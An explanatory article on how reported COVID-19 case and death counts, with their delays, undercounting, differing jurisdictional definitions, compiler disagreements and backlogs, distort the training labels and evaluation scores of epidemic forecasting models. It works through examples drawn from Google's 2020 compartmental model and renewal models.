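# Reliability of Reported Case and Death Counts as Training Signals for Epidemic Forecasting Models

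## From infections to training labels

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many people will catch an infectious disease, enter hospital with it or die of it over the coming days and weeks. Hospitals use these forecasts to plan beds and staff, and governments consult them when they impose or lift restrictions. A forecasting model contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the model reproduces the past counts that health authorities published, such as daily new cases or weekly deaths. A recorded series used as a training target is called a supervision signal, and each count in it is a label.

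Nobody can go back and count the infections of March 2020 to check a training label, as a person can look again at a photograph to check that it shows a cat. During the COVID-19 pandemic, which supplies most of the evidence on the subject, the published counts were incomplete and late, authorities revised them, and each jurisdiction (a state, county, prefecture or country that collects its own figures) compiled them by its own rules. A model trained on such counts therefore learns about both the epidemic and the reporting system, and the labels alone are not enough to separate the two.

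### The path of a case

According to figures in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026), by Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, COVID-19 symptoms appeared about five days after exposure, and the case was reported about five days after that. A person who caught the virus on Thursday 1 October 2020 would therefore have felt ill around 6 October.

Many infections drop out before this point or just after it. People without symptoms have little reason to seek a test, and people with symptoms may not get one. *Comparison of longitudinal trends in self-reported symptoms and COVID-19 case activity* cites surveys from Canada's first wave in which only 2–9% of people with symptoms matching COVID-19 received a viral test. Some of them will have had another illness, so this figure does not give the share of infections that were missed. Authorities may also ration tests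 when infections surge, so the count falls furthest short when the epidemic is largest. The share of infections that reaches the published count is called ascertainment. Goldwasser and colleagues cite an estimate of 13% for COVID-19 up to September 2020.

Suppose our patient does take a test. *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium* reports that people with symptoms were swabbed an average of 2.3 days after symptoms began and had a positive result after 2.9 days. On that schedule, our patient's result comes back on 9 October. The laboratory must then notify the local health department. *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting*, a pre-pandemic study of one large county, found that electronic laboratory reports arrived an average of 2.0 days after the test, faxed or manually uploaded ones after 3.6 days, and reports from doctors and clinics 10.5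 days after diagnosis. The slowest reports took about a year. Our patient's result is sent electronically, reaches the department on Saturday the 10th, and appears in the public total on Monday the 12th.

Reporting delay depends on the surveillance system as much as on the disease. In the Philippines in early 2023, *Optimizing surveillance post-pandemic* found a median of 3 days from symptoms to a returned laboratory result in the dedicated COVID-19 system. Notice to the regional health office took 14 days in the system for influenza-like illness and 20 days in the system for severe respiratory infections. In Brazil's national database of severe respiratory illness, the median time from first symptoms to entry is 11 days, according to *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives in Brazil*.

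The case now has an event date for each thing that happened to the patient, such as the test, and a report date, the day the case entered the published count. Model builders often had only the report date. The most widely used American dataset came from Johns Hopkins University, which gathered totals from state and county health departments. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public project that collected forecasts from many teams in one format, took its case and death counts from that dataset. The Hub defined a week's incident count (the new events in a period) as the difference between the cumulative counts (the running totals) on two consecutive Saturdays (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). Our patient caught the virus in the week that ended on 3 October but counts as a case of the week that ended on the 17th. If a laboratory clears a backlog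 of 500 old results that same Monday, all 500 are counted in that week too, which looks like a sudden outbreak in the data.

### The path of a death

A death in the United States can reach the public by two routes. In the first, health departments add it to the daily totals they keep for case surveillance. *Provisional Mortality Data* (Ahmad, Cisewski and colleagues, 2021) notes that these totals are timely but can be too low because reports are missing or late. The second route is the death certificate. In Oregon, for example, a funeral director starts the certificate, a medical professional supplies the cause of death, and the state's vital records office registers the certificate (State of Oregon, *Current Process*). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, asks whoever certifies the cause to give their best medical judgment based on the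 available information.

The state office sends the certificate to the National Center for Health Statistics, part of CDC, which converts the written causes into standard codes. CDC's *Technical Notes* on its provisional COVID-19 counts report that software codes about 90% of deaths within seconds. Staff code the other 10% by hand, typically within a week, and deaths that involve influenza or pneumonia are more likely to need this. The notes also report that in 2021 data, the count of COVID-19 deaths was 65% complete two weeks after the deaths occurred, 85% after four weeks and 95% after eight. Filing the certificate can also be slow. *COVID-19 Death Determination Methods, Minnesota, USA, 2020–2022* found that the median time from death to filing was 8 days or less for most groups, but 22 days for deaths with an autopsy and 40 days for children.

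The delay comes from relying on death certificates, and other systems can count deaths faster. Belgium set up a special surveillance system during its first wave, and *Establishing an ad hoc COVID-19 mortality surveillance during the first epidemic wave* reports that the system received reports of 85% of deaths within two days.

Death counts can also miss COVID-19 deaths, because without a positive test a certifier may attribute the death to pneumonia or influenza. The data guide *NCHS Mortality Data* notes that the two American sources also date deaths differently. Certificate data use the week the death occurred, while the Johns Hopkins series uses the day a local health department reported it. The two sources therefore give modellers different curves of COVID-19 deaths for the same epidemic.

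### An observation equation

*Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, a study of New York City's surge in September 2020, sorts the faults on the path of a case into underreporting, testing delay and reporting delay. One equation can hold all of them, along with weekly rhythms and backlogs:

y(t) = d(t) × a(t) × Σₖ [x(t − k) × p(k)] + noise(t) + B(t)

The left side, y(t), is the count published for day t. The number of people infected k days earlier is x(t − k), and p(k) is the probability that a reported infection is reported exactly k days after it occurs. The sum covers every possible delay, and the probabilities add up to one. The delay k includes both testing and reporting delays. Ascertainment, a(t), is the share of infections that are ever counted. The weekday factor, d(t), averages one over the week and drops below one on days when offices report less, usually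 the weekend. The part of a model that turns true events into reported counts is called an observation model. Goldwasser and colleagues use the product of the first three terms. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (Temfack and Wyse, 2026) uses the same product and gives each age group its own ascertainment. The extra term B(t) accounts for backlogs, which neither paper's equation includes.

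In a simplified example, infections double daily, from 1,000 three days ago to 2,000 two days ago, 4,000 yesterday and 8,000 today. Reports take one day with probability 0.2, two days with probability 0.5 and three days with probability 0.3. These delays are far too short for COVID-19, but they keep the arithmetic simple. If every infection were reported, today's expected count would be 800 + 1,000 + 300 = 2,100. With ascertainment of 13%, it is 273. If today is a Sunday with a weekday factor of 0.7, it falls to 191, about 2% of today's new infections.

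The noise term accounts for the remaining variation in the counts. The simplest choice is the Poisson distribution, under which a count with a mean of 200 has a standard deviation of about 14. Reported counts usually vary more than this, so Temfack and Wyse use a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is the mean plus the mean squared divided by a dispersion parameter. With that parameter at 10, the standard deviation of the same count is about 65. A noise term that allows this much variation can also absorb systematic patterns. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) fits one model to daily cases without weekday factors, and the model treats the regular weekend dip as random variation.

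The same equation applies to deaths, but the delay is longer and a(t) is the probability that an infection is fatal multiplied by the probability that the death is recorded as due to the disease.

Low ascertainment does little harm for some purposes if it is constant. Goldwasser and colleagues estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. A constant a cancels out in their method because, even if only 13% of infections are ever detected, detected infections grow at the same rate as all infections. The size of the epidemic remains unknown, since 100 reports a day are equally compatible with 1,000 infections at 10% ascertainment and 500 at 20%. If ascertainment changes, case data cannot distinguish a halving of a(t) from a halving of infections, because both produce the same reports. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore take a changing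 ascertainment rate from other data, for example from surveys that test blood samples for antibodies.

### Training against a reported count

Training a model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A common loss is the sum, over every day and place, of the squared difference between the predicted and reported counts. The computer calculates the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

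Infections drive the epidemic, but no dataset records them, so this procedure uses the reported count in place of the truth and checks the model's infections only through the reports they imply. Suppose a model has the infections, ascertainment and delays of the example above exactly right but lacks a weekday factor. It predicts 273 for the Sunday, the published figure is 191, and the squared error is 6,724. Taken alone, that Sunday pushes the parameters away from the correct answer. Over a full week the pushes roughly balance because the weekday factors average one, but nothing balances the errors caused by a backlog.

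### MAE and WIS

Researchers who compare finished forecasts mostly use measures that penalize large misses less than squared error does. *GrowthPredict*, a tutorial on fitting growth curves, gives the formula for the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the misses. Suppose a model forecasts 100, 120 and 40 deaths for three counties, which then report 150, 110 and 30. The misses are 50, 10 and 10, so the MAE is 23.3 deaths. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the reported count before averaging, which gives about 25% here. The miss of 10 in the third county adds as much to the MAPE as the miss of 50 in the first, because each is a third of the reported count.

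Both measures evaluate only a single best guess. Many forecasts also include intervals, such as "between 70 and 140 deaths, with 80% probability". *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes the weighted interval score (WIS) for these forecasts, where lower is better. The score for one interval is its width, plus a penalty if the reported count falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the count to the nearer end of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the probability the forecaster left outside the interval. WIS is the sum of half the absolute error of the median forecast and each interval's score multiplied by α/2, divided by the number of intervals plus one half.

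The first county reported 150 deaths, against a median forecast of 100 and an 80% interval of 70 to 140. The interval is 70 wide, the count exceeds its upper limit by 10, and α is 0.2, so the interval score is 70 + 10 × 10 = 170. The WIS is (0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 170) / 1.5 = 28. A forecast with the same median and a narrower interval of 90 to 110 would have scored 44.7. A point forecast of 100 would have scored 50, because the WIS of a point forecast equals its absolute error. If the county had reported 100 deaths, the forecast with the narrower interval would have scored better, with a WIS of 1.3 compared with 4.7. The Forecast Hub applied the same formula with eleven intervals.

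Errors in the labels carry over into these scores. If 40 of the 150 deaths came from a backlog, the week itself had 110. The first forecast has an absolute error of 10 and a WIS of 8 when scored against 110, but 50 and 28 when scored against the published count.

### Google's model of 2020

*Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Arık, Li and colleagues, 2020) is a convenient running example because it specifies which published series trains which part of its model. A team at Google built the model by extending a classical compartmental model, which divides a population into groups such as susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered and moves people between them at set daily rates. The Google model splits the infected and recovered groups into documented and undocumented, and adds compartments for hospital, intensive care, ventilators and death.

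In this model, every infected person starts out undocumented. An undocumented person either recovers without being diagnosed or moves to the documented infected compartment at the diagnosis rate. A documented person can then recover, enter hospital or die. The published series correspond to the compartments as follows.

| Compartment | Published series that trains it |
|---|---|
| Susceptible; exposed | None |
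| Undocumented infected; undocumented recovered | None |
| Documented infected | Only the confirmed-case total, as part of a sum |
| Documented recovered | The confirmed-case total, and recoveries where published |
| Hospitalized, with intensive care and ventilators | The confirmed-case total, and hospital counts where published |
| Dead | Reported deaths, and the confirmed-case total |

The model is trained to match the confirmed-case total with a sum of compartments, because everyone who ever tested positive must now be infected, recovered, in hospital or dead. It matches reported deaths with a single compartment. The designers assumed that all published deaths come from documented cases, so the model has no compartment for someone who died at home without a test. If the death certificate still names COVID-19, the model has to count that death among its documented patients.

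The flows between compartments determine ascertainment and delay, without a separate observation model. If 2% of the undocumented infected are diagnosed each day and 8% recover unseen, one in five eventually becomes a confirmed case, and the average stay in the compartment is ten days. But those two rates also determine how long an undetected person keeps infecting others, and both appear in the formula that Arık and colleagues derive for the reproduction number. So when a laboratory speeds up its paperwork, fitting the model to the new counts may change its estimates of how the disease spreads.

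The rates are not fixed numbers. The model computes each of them, for each place and day, from covariates, meaning background data such as mobility, population density or school closures:

rate = L + (U − L) × σ(c + bᵢ + w · zᵢ(t))

L and U are the lowest and highest values allowed. The covariates of place i on day t are zᵢ(t), and their weights w are the same for every place. The global bias c is a constant shared by all places, and the location bias bᵢ is a constant specific to place i. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the diagnosis rate, L is 0 and U is 0.1, so a bracketed sum of 0 gives a rate of 5% a day, and adding a location bias of 1 raises it to 7.3%. Because the weights are shared, estimates for a county with few cases also draw on data from other places. A penalty on large location biases is meant to keep the model from memorizing each place,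 and the model forecast worse without it. The location bias can adjust each rate for a county's unusual reporting, but only by a constant. If the county's reporting changes halfway through the year, the model can account for the change only through a covariate that happens to track it.

The design worked when judged by the reported counts. For 14-day forecasts of state deaths issued on 19 May 2020, the model had an MAE of 35.8, while four well-known competitors had between 43.7 and 71.4. For forecasts issued three weeks later, one of those competitors, a simpler compartmental model tuned only to deaths, did better, with an MAE of 22.3 against 28.8. When Arık and colleagues removed the computed rates from their model, its error on three test dates rose from 32.9 to 69.2, from 23.8 to 36.8, and from 26.5 to 28.7. *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19* (Arık,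 Shor and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the daily forecasts that a later version, which added vaccination, issued in the United States and Japan from November 2020. That version's American case and death labels still came from Johns Hopkins.

### Models in use in 2026

Compartmental models have remained in use since Google's 2020 model, but much current work relies on renewal models, which have no compartments. In a renewal model, today's infections equal the reproduction number times a weighted sum of recent infections. The weights express how likely an infected person is to pass the virus on after one day, two days and so on. Temfack and Wyse describe such models as more economical than age-structured compartmental ones, and fit theirs to Irish cases from March to July 2022.

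Tools differ in how they treat the labels. EpiEstim, a popular program, uses reported cases in place of infections, so its estimates lag behind the epidemic. EpiNow2 reconstructs the hidden infections through an explicit observation model, but a fit can take an hour or more. Goldwasser and colleagues built ConvRt to do the same reconstruction much faster.

Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, add agent-based models, which simulate individual people and their contacts, and machine-learning models that draw on searches, mobility or wastewater. Ensembles, which merge the forecasts of many teams, became the Forecast Hub's main product. Memon and colleagues also test a language model fine-tuned on weekly data from the 50 US states. It reads a written summary of a state's situation and predicts which of five trends hospitalizations will follow in the coming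 week. The researchers chose hospitalizations because the true number of infected people can rarely be observed.

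## Differences in how places count cases and deaths

A model that forecasts for a whole country usually trains on counts from many jurisdictions. In the United States, these come from 56 state and territorial systems. Kara Schechtman and Sara Simon worked on the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort to compile them. Their Atlantic article, *America’s Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data*, describes how differently those systems defined and published the same quantities. Little of that variation was well documented. Unless its developers account for the differences, the model treats a case in one jurisdiction as equivalent to a case in another.

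### Which infections count as cases

The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists published a standard definition of a COVID-19 case on 5 April 2020. The Government Accountability Office summarizes it in *COVID-19 Data Quality and Considerations for Modeling and Analysis* (2020). A confirmed case needs a positive laboratory test for the virus itself. A probable case can be based on symptoms and known exposure, on weaker laboratory evidence plus either symptoms or known exposure, or on a death certificate.

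States could apply the definition as they liked because reporting to CDC is voluntary. A year into the pandemic, according to The Atlantic, at least five of the 56 jurisdictions still published only confirmed cases. A few others mixed probable cases into the confirmed total or did not make their definition clear.

Suppose the patient whose positive result came back on 9 October 2020 had taken a rapid antigen test, which detects a viral protein, instead of a laboratory PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material. Depending on the state, the health department would have published the result as a probable case or left it out. In either case, the result might never have reached the department, because schools and nursing homes had begun giving antigen tests and the channels for reporting results were new.

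States also counted testing differently, with some counting the people tested and others counting the tests. If 1,000 people take 1,500 tests and 100 of the people are found to be infected, the share of positives is 10% when counted by people and 6.7% when counted by tests. This difference affects a model's inputs as well as its labels. Arık and colleagues use confirmed cases per test as a covariate for the diagnosis rate and for the rate at which infected people pass on the virus, with the same weight in every state. Their model would therefore give different rates to two states with identical epidemics and testing if one counted people and the other counted tests. The problem shrank over time, and all but two jurisdictions eventually counted tests.

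### Which deaths count, where and when

CDC gave states no guidance on how to count COVID-19 deaths. Some states counted deaths among people already on their list of cases, some counted death certificates that named the disease, and many combined the two. Schechtman and Simon found that, on average, states that counted deaths among known cases fell short of the national death-certificate count by the same amount as states that used certificates. This finding contradicts the common suspicion that counting deaths among known cases inflates the total. Individual states may still have differed widely from the average, and GAO notes that states also varied in whether they included probable deaths.

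Death certificate data, which date each death by the week it occurred, also fill in at very different speeds from state to state. GAO reports that 63% of American deaths reached the national statistics center within ten days, but the share was more than 75% in twenty states and less than 1% in three. If two states each have 100 deaths in the same week, ten days later one may show more than 75 and the other none, so their recent curves would mostly reflect how quickly they process death certificates.

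CDC warned users of its website that not all jurisdictions publish every day. If a county has a steady 20 cases a day but publishes once a week, its daily series shows six zeros and then 140. A model that predicts 20 cases every day is exactly right about the epidemic, but its squared errors for the week add up to 6 × 400 + 14,400 = 16,800. For a neighboring county with the same epidemic that publishes daily, they add up to zero. Training on weekly totals removes this difference but makes the series coarser.

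Health departments also differ in which county they assign a case to. Some use the county where the patient lives and others the county where the patient is treated, and a case whose county is unsettled may go into a separate "unknown" category. A villager treated in a city hospital can therefore be counted as a city case. A county model will then fit that case to the city's mobility and population density, although the infection happened elsewhere. The standard records that states send to the federal government include both the county of residence and the county where the case was identified or the death occurred, but a public county series counts each case or death in only one county.

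Organizations that compile the counts add their own rules. The New York Times assigned cases to the place of treatment. *Reliability of COVID-19 data* (Miller, Charepoo and colleagues, 2022) points out that this counts a visitor twice in the national total if the home state also reports the case. The newspaper also merged the five counties of New York City into one, so *Investigating associations between COVID-19 mortality and population-level health and socioeconomic indicators* uses separate figures for those counties from USAFacts, a nonprofit compiler. Its county dataset therefore combines two sources with different rules.

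### The same epidemic in different datasets

American modellers could hardly avoid using such compilers. *Web-Based COVID-19 Dashboards and Trackers in the United States* reports that CDC published case counts by state but not by county through the autumn of 2020, so every national county-level map relied on an outside organization that had gathered the figures from state and local websites. Several researchers have since tested how closely these compilations agree.

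Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure*, plotted daily COVID-19 deaths in New York State from five sources for 15 March to 5 June 2020. They found substantial differences, including between two series from Johns Hopkins University. One series contained raw daily reports, and the other was a corrected time series in which the corrections produced a negative number of deaths on 19 April. The New York Times counted only confirmed deaths until 6 May and then added probable ones, which produced a spike.

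Four well-known forecasting models trained on three of these sources. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation model used the New York Times. The Los Alamos model and the deaths-only compartmental model that beat Google's in June used the raw Johns Hopkins reports. The University of Texas model used the New York Times until 5 May, then the corrected Johns Hopkins series with the negative day removed. Any comparison of these models therefore partly compares their labels. But the forecasts were still inaccurate when Chin and colleagues scored each model against the source it had trained on, with only 10.2% of predictions coming within 10% of the count.

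Miller and colleagues measured how closely five American compilers of case and death counts agreed from 15 March to 30 June 2020: Johns Hopkins, the New York Times, USAFacts, the COVID Tracking Project and their own volunteer project, BroadStreet. They used three-day averages, because the raw daily counts agreed too poorly to be useful, and dropped negative counts. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sources agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Nationally, the ten pairs of compilers averaged 0.86 for cases and 0.66 for deaths. Agreement on deaths averaged 0.94 in South Dakota and 0.20 in New York.

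Much of the daily disagreement concerns timing. Miller and colleagues print the new cases that three compilers recorded over the same nine days in 2020:

| | 23 Apr | 24 Apr | 25 Apr | 26 Apr | 27 Apr | 28 Apr | 29 Apr | 30 Apr | 1 May | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler 1 | 87 | 167 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −59 | 32 | 67 | 0 | 294 |
| Compiler 2 | 46 | 41 | 28 | 36 | 23 | 21 | 32 | 19 | 48 | 294 |
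| Compiler 3 | 41 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 32 | 67 | 0 | 248 |

Compilers 1 and 2 end with the same total, but the daily counts used to train a model would show a sharp outbreak in one series and a gradual decline in the other. Compilers' figures can still differ over longer periods. At the end of June, New York's fatality rate (deaths divided by cases) was 6.3% using one compiler's figures and 8.2% using another's.

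Counts from different sources can also agree well. *CovidCounties is an interactive real time tracker of the COVID19 pandemic* compared the New York Times county counts with those published by California and Connecticut. The R² values, which measure how closely two series move together, ranged from 0.71 to 1.

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Daily Number of Reported COVID-19 Cases in 191 Countries*, compared case counts from Johns Hopkins and the World Health Organization (WHO). They divided the Johns Hopkins count of new cases by the WHO count for each country and day from 22 January 2020 to the end of 2022, then averaged the ratios for each country. The average was between 0.9 and 1.1 in only 60 of the 191 countries. Averages ranged from 0.92 in Turkey to 2.48 in Sudan, with a median of 1.14. In 110 countries, the standard deviation of the daily ratio was larger than its mean.

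Liu and colleagues suggest that Johns Hopkins recorded more cases than WHO because it drew on more sources. Timing probably also explains a good part of the gap, because the daily variation is very large. An average of daily ratios can exceed 1 even when two sources only assign the same cases to different days. If Johns Hopkins records 200 cases and then 100, and WHO records 100 and then 200, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and their mean is 1.25, although both sources have 300 cases. The paper's abstract reports that the inconsistency fell slightly over the three years, but the regressions show a slight rise, with the gap growing in 84 countries and shrinking in 40.

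These comparisons measure how much the labels change depending on which source a modeller downloads, but they cannot show which source is right. The differences between sources are in addition to any differences in how the health departments counted cases and deaths.

### Two counties with the same epidemic

By 19 June 2020, New Jersey had reported nearly 1,900 cases per 100,000 people and Hawaii about 50, according to GAO. The counts alone are not enough to determine how much of that gap came from differences in infections and how much from differences in testing and case definitions.

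Counties A and B each have 100,000 people, of whom 10,000 have caught the virus and 50 have died, so the true fatality rate is 0.5% in both. County A finds 20% of its infections and County B finds 50%, perhaps because B has more test sites and publishes probable cases. Both counties record every death.

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ascertainment | 20% | 50% |
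| Reported cases | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Reported deaths | 50 | 50 |
| Deaths per reported case | 2.5% | 1% |
| People not yet infected | 90,000 | 90,000 |

The disease looks two and a half times as deadly in County A as in County B. A model that treats reported cases as the total number of infections also estimates that 98,000 people in A and 95,000 in B are still susceptible. Assuming the same ascertainment rate for both counties does not correct these estimates. At 35%, the model estimates 5,714 past infections in A and 14,286 in B, which leaves 94,286 and 85,714 people susceptible.

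This changes the forecast. If an infected person would infect 1.1 others when nobody is immune, and infection gives full immunity, the true reproduction number is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 in both counties, so both epidemics are shrinking very slowly. The model that assumes 35% ascertainment gets 1.04 for A and 0.94 for B, so it forecasts growth in A and a clear decline in B. The error is small early in an epidemic, when almost everybody is susceptible whatever the ascertainment, and grows as infections accumulate.

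Differences in ascertainment between places do not affect growth rates as long as ascertainment in each place stays constant, as in the method of Goldwasser and colleagues. If weekly infections rise from 1,000 to 1,200, County A reports 200 and then 240, and County B reports 500 and then 600. Reported cases grow by 20% in both, so a model trained on growth could learn from both counties without knowing what share of infections each one reports. The differences still affect anything that depends on a level, such as the number of people still susceptible, the fatality rate, or the number of beds that a given number of reported cases will fill.

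### What a location bias can absorb

The location bias in Google's model seems well suited to capturing the difference between counties A and B. If 8% of undetected infected people recover each day, 20% ascertainment in A requires a diagnosis rate of 2% a day, and 50% ascertainment in B requires 8%. The model calculates this rate as 0.1 × σ(s), so the bracketed sum s must be −1.39 for A and +1.39 for B. If the two counties have the same covariates and the shared part of s is zero, location biases of −1.39 and +1.39 reproduce the difference exactly.

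Arık and colleagues penalize location biases by a constant λ times the sum of their squares, which comes to 3.84λ for these two. Halving both biases cuts the penalty to a quarter, 0.96λ, but the implied ascertainment becomes 29% in A and 45% in B, so from 10,000 infections the model would predict about 2,900 and 4,500 cases. This fits both counties worse. However, the model is also less able to explain each place's counts with a separate bias, so it has to fit covariate weights that work everywhere.

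That trade has a drawback when places count differently. The penalty applies to the location biases but not to the covariate weights, so the model incurs the least penalty by attributing a reporting difference to any covariate that correlates with it. If poorer counties test less, their deaths per reported case will be higher, and the model can account for this by learning that poverty raises the death rate. Arık and colleagues found that having more households on public assistance was associated with higher death rates, and they called the pattern meaningful. Some of it may well be real, but scarce testing in poor places would also have produced it.

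The counts also cannot confirm that a bias is correct, since 4,000 infections at 50% ascertainment would give County A the same 2,000 cases. A lower starting number of infections can produce this smaller outbreak without adding to the penalty, while unequal diagnosis rates increase it. The penalty therefore favors the smaller outbreak, which is the wrong answer here.

Even a correct bias affects modeled transmission, because the diagnosis rate also helps determine how long an undetected person stays infectious, which averages 10 days in County A but only 6.25 in County B. If County B reports more cases only because it publishes probable ones, people there are not diagnosed any sooner, but the model still shortens the time in which they infect others. An observation model with a separate ascertainment rate for each county, like the one Temfack and Wyse use for age groups, would separate reporting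 from transmission if other data, such as antibody surveys, determined those rates.

A constant also cannot correct for every stable difference in reporting. Suppose one county publishes its cases five days later than its neighbor. While cases double every week, its count on any given day is 39% lower than the neighbor's, because cases grow by a factor of 2^(5/7), or 1.64, in five days. Once cases halve every week, its count is 64% higher. The bias needed to correct for the delay therefore changes sign when cases go from rising to falling, even though the delay itself stays the same.

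### Is sharing worth it?

Fitting a separate model to each place would avoid these distortions, but most places have too little data. *PECAIQR* (Bao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the California Institute of Technology, fitted a compartmental model to US counties one at a time. In the vast majority of counties, where deaths were few or erratic, the model could not consistently beat a forecast of zero deaths. The students then looked for ways to guess the parameters of these counties from similar ones, which is a form of sharing information between places.

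When Arık and colleagues at Google tested each part of the later version separately, sharing information across locations improved the MAPE for confirmed cases by 0.7%, with an uncertainty of 0.8%, which is compatible with no gain. The test included places with plenty of data as well as places with little, so it may understate the benefit for small counties, but the result is not evidence that pooling overcomes differences in counting.

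Researchers still work with models that learn from many places, including the language model that Memon and colleagues tested in 2026. That model predicts a trend, and fixed differences in how completely each state counts affect a trend less than a level.

### Which places dominate the training

When a shared model is trained on squared error, places that report more cases have more influence on its parameters. Suppose a forecast is 10% too low in two counties, one of which reports 1,000 cases and the other 100. The forecast misses by 100 cases in the first county and 10 in the second, so the squared errors are 10,000 and 100. The first county contributes 100 times as much to the training loss, even though the percentage error is the same in both.

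Google's loss reduces this imbalance by dividing each squared error by the total of the reported series. If each place's error is divided by that place's own total, and the large county's total is ten times the small one's, the ratio falls from 100:1 to 10:1. The statistical argument for this divisor is that chance then contributes about equally from every place, because under the Poisson distribution the expected squared error from chance alone equals the mean count. Dividing by the square of the total would give equal percentage errors equal weight, but random noise from a county with 2 deaths a week would then count a hundred times as much as noise from a county with 200.

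Arık and colleagues acknowledge that places with high counts dominate the learning when all locations have equal weight. They consider this often desirable because they wanted a national measure that represents every individual. But the shared weights then also reflect how the largest jurisdictions count. If those jurisdictions publish probable cases and a small county does not, the county's forecasts lean toward the larger jurisdictions' definition, except as far as the county's own penalized bias term corrects for this.

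During the evaluation of the later version, 77.7% of Japanese prefectures had fewer than 30 deaths in a 28-day period, compared with 0.4% of locations in the United States. Arık and colleagues conclude that a small number of prefectures dominated the training. The error for new deaths nationwide was 28.8% in Japan and 7.1% in the United States. Fewer cases to learn from and the lack of Japanese hospital data probably also contributed to that gap.

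The MAPE used for testing instead gives a prefecture with 3 deaths as much weight as Tokyo. The model had learned mainly from the large prefectures, but most of the prefectures in the test were small. A modeller can easily change each place's weight in the loss, and Arık and colleagues suggest doing so where an application needs particular accuracy for some places, such as those with older residents. They did not tune such weights themselves.

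## Sudden changes in reporting

Health departments also changed how they counted during the epidemic, and a constant location bias cannot account for such a change. The labels before and after it measure different things, and often nothing in the data marks when the change happened.

### Five kinds of break

A sudden change in reporting shows up differently in the data depending on its cause and on whether the model trains on daily counts or, like Google's, on cumulative totals.

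| Break | Trace in daily counts | Trace in running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | One spike | One upward jump |
| New definition | A lasting step up or down, often with a spike or a negative count on the first day | A jump or drop, then a different slope |
| Downward correction | One low or negative count | A drop |
| Move from daily to weekly publication | Six zeros, then a week's events on one day | A staircase |
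| Change in testing | A slow drift | A slow change of slope |

Early in Malaysia's epidemic, the new cases reported on one Monday lay far outside the range of the model in *A data driven change-point epidemic model*. The paper attributes this to a backlog, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Some backlogs contain very old cases. A report of 9 August 2019 on the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo listed 104 cases for the latest week, including one patient who had fallen ill 45 weeks earlier. *Nowcast-It*, a toolbox from December 2025 for adjusting recent counts that are still incomplete, suggests that a local review of old cases may have caused the delay.

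Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began, changed its reporting criteria in February 2020. Lauren Gardner, who led the Johns Hopkins dashboard, marked the change on a chart of Chinese cases in slides hosted by the Future of Privacy Forum (2020). West Virginia's death total dropped sharply in May 2021, and Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, infer that the state had redefined a COVID-19 death.

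Corrections can produce impossible numbers, such as negative daily counts, when they are not applied to earlier dates. Santa Barbara County in California reported 2,742 cumulative cases on 26 June 2020 and 2,712 the next day, according to *A Multi-Period Curve Fitting Model for Short-Term Prediction of the COVID-19 Spread*. The difference gives −30 new cases for 27 June. CDC warned that a jurisdiction could report a negative number of probable cases on a day when it disproved more than it added.

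The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control moved from daily to weekly reporting in December 2020. Our World in Data (2020), a website that supplied its figures to many researchers, switched to Johns Hopkins data to keep its updates daily. If a modeller instead leaves the weekly figures in a daily series, the 7-day average for a place with a steady 100 cases a day falls to 14 over the first six days and returns to 100 on the seventh. It then stays at 100 because every window contains exactly one weekly report, but the training data still include a false drop and recovery.

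Changing the data source can also change the past counts used as training labels. When Johns Hopkins stopped collecting data in March 2023, Our World in Data (2023) replaced its entire series with figures from the World Health Organization. A model retrained that month could therefore have received different counts for 2020 than it had before.

Changes in testing are the hardest to assign a date to. *Patterns of the COVID-19 pandemic spread around the world*, whose data end on 28 March 2020, already treats changes in testing policy within a country as a difficulty. Later, home tests moved many diagnoses out of the laboratory. Johns Hopkins University removed home tests from one Texas county's case total, according to a note in its *COVID-19 Data Repository*. As more people test at home, a series that excludes those tests captures a smaller share of infections. If infections hold steady at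 1,000 a day while the share reported falls from 20% to 10% over ten weeks, reported cases fall from 200 to 100 a day, a decline of about 7% a week that is too gradual to make any single day look wrong.

### A backlog of 700 deaths

Suppose a state has 100 deaths a day for 14 days and on the last day also publishes 700 older deaths. The reported series then has 13 days at 100 and one at 800. A model that can predict only a single constant, trained on squared error, predicts the mean, which the backlog raises from 100 to 150. Predicting 100 gives an error of 700 on the last day and none on the others, for a total loss of 490,000. Predicting 150 gives an error of 50 on each of the first 13 days and 650 on the last, for a lower total loss of 455,000. The same model trained on absolute error predicts the median, which stays at 100.

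Many modellers smooth daily counts with a 7-day average, which spreads the spike without removing it. If deaths continue at 100 a day, the average doubles to 200 for a week, starting on the day the backlog is reported, and then returns to 100.

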